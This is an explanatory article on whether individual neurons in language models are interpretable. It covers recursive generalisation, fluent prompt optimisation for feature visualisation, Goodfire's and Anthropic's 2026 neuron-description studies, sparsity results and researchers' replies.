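Cammarata's wider explanation for neurons with several apparent meanings is *recursive generalisation*. As a neuron develops, it extends from one input to related ones, and the last may have little in common with the first. In a language model, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2020, *Curve Detectors* had similarly interpreted curve neurons' weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of how they detect curves, not as a second function.

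The two sides sometimes disagree more about how to describe a neuron than about the facts. If a neuron responds to both "do it yourself" and "diy", someone who knows that one abbreviates the other may say it has one meaning, while someone who sees only the text may say it has two. A single synthesised image or passage would be a poor guide to this neuron because it would probably show only one of the two forms.

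### Why a search cannot slide from word to word

Most of the dispute now concerns language models. Ordinary activation maximisation does not work on them because it changes the input gradually, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter, and words cannot be changed gradually. A language model converts each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. A program can follow the gradient on those numbers, but it usually ends up with numbers that do not match any token.

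Suppose each token's embedding is a single number $e$, with token A at 0, B at 1 and C at 4, and a neuron's activation is $3e - e^2$. The highest activation is 2.25, at $e = 1.5$, where there is no token. The gradient at A is 3, which predicts a gain of 3 from switching to B and 12 from switching to C. B actually gives an activation of 2 and C gives −4. The predictions are wrong because the gradient is accurate only for small changes in $e$, and replacing a token is a large change.

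In *What does BERT dream of?* (2020), Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler tried to adapt feature visualisation to BERT by searching over blends of tokens and pushing them back towards real ones, but this did not lead to a reliable method. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) that the technique had not previously worked on language models.

They built on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for attacking language models. That method uses the gradient only to draw up a list of promising replacements, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. In the example above it would consider C, find that it lowers the activation, and choose B. By itself, such a search tends to produce gibberish, the textual equivalent of high-frequency noise. Thompson and colleagues therefore also reward fluency, measured by how predictable each token is to a language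 model. For a prompt $t$ with $n$ tokens, the quantity to maximise is roughly

$$a(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} \big(-\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\big),$$

where $a(t)$ is the activation and $p$ the probability that the language model assigns to each token given the ones before it.

The best value of $\lambda$ is hard to know in advance, so Evolutionary Prompt Optimization keeps prompts for several values at once. Suppose one prompt has an activation of 10 and an average penalty of 9, a second has 8 and 5, and a third has 5 and 3. The first scores best with $\lambda = 0.25$, the second with $\lambda = 1$, and the third with $\lambda = 2$. A user sees all three and can judge how much of the activation depends on strange text, a trade-off that image searches rarely show as openly.

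The method works for neurons, the model's output scores and any direction in a layer. Thompson and colleagues compared the prompts it produces with dataset examples. They see its main use as automatically exploring how a model responds to text slightly different from what it normally receives.

### From dataset examples to written descriptions

Most researchers nevertheless rely on dataset examples for language models. The text is readable without an image prior, and a program can search billions of words without computing gradients. The program can also mark the activation on every token, showing which word made the neuron respond. This partly solves the old problem with image examples, where a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show which of the two the neuron responds to.

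Dataset examples still don't show how a neuron affects the model's output. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that "boat" would come next, and the tool missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, gives another example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description based on its inputs did not mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different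 occasions, so this does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning.

Goodfire's companion study, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, looks at both the inputs and the effects. AI agents run experiments on neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. The researchers then test the descriptions in several ways:

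- **Detection.** A model that has read the description predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers switch the neuron off, which makes the language model worse, and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired.
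- **Input synthesis.** A model writes new text from the description, and the researchers measure how strongly it activates the neuron. The text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Input synthesis starts with an interpretation of a neuron, and the neuron's response to new text may then show that it is wrong. In feature visualisation, a researcher normally synthesises an input first and interprets it afterwards, and an appealing interpretation can be wrong. The Google researchers who pasted a baseball beside a whale had used the same logic as input synthesis on images.

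Success shows that the description names something sufficient to activate the neuron, but not that the description is complete. If a neuron responds to Colorado and, much more rarely, to tornadoes, a passage full of Colorado place names could exceed the highest recorded activation without revealing the response to tornadoes. Detection against random text is also a fairly easy test. The description "geography" might do well, whereas distinguishing Colorado from Utah would require the correct description.

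### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues also argue that a neuron's strong activations matter most. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the layers they studied to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This would make neurons easier to study, because researchers could largely ignore the weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, which weakens one practical reason for training an autoencoder.

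The result differs from what Oikarinen and Weng found in a ResNet-50, where most of a channel's effect came from photographs outside its top 10%. But Tigges and colleagues compare neurons on the same token, while Oikarinen and Weng compare one channel's responses to different photographs. A channel can matter on many ordinary photographs even if only a few channels matter on each.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an independent group, inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. With so many neurons involved, someone could understand each one and still be unable to follow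 how the model processes a single token.

The figure of 7.8% for the activations Goodfire kept also excludes part of the network. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, the experts. Another expert processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share to about 18%, or 12% if the program ranks all the neurons together, according to inneratom-ai. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before the neurons received them. The group had not yet checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model.

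### Replies to the neuron argument

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, collects the first reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata, who wrote the post, agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

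Cammarata's figures for language models are also provisional. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. He says the number depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, as may a change in what researchers accept as an explanation. Tigges and colleagues themselves say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

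Another objection is that a description that works on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand these models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. Synthesised inputs could help if the search for them looks for exceptions to a description as well as stronger examples of it.

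Both sides may be right about different parts of a model. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream, which has to carry information for all the later layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in this stream, where the need for compression is greatest. She does not expect it in the neurons of the feed-forward layers, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, it would be reasonable to visualise those neurons, but researchers would still need learned directions for the stream. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so her argument does not settle what its neurons do.

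Practical results do not clearly favour either kind of target. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer language models. The neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering with them worked about as well as trained methods. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes the full decomposition of networks its main aim, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The inneratom-ai group has announced a labelling study that may provide the most direct test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.
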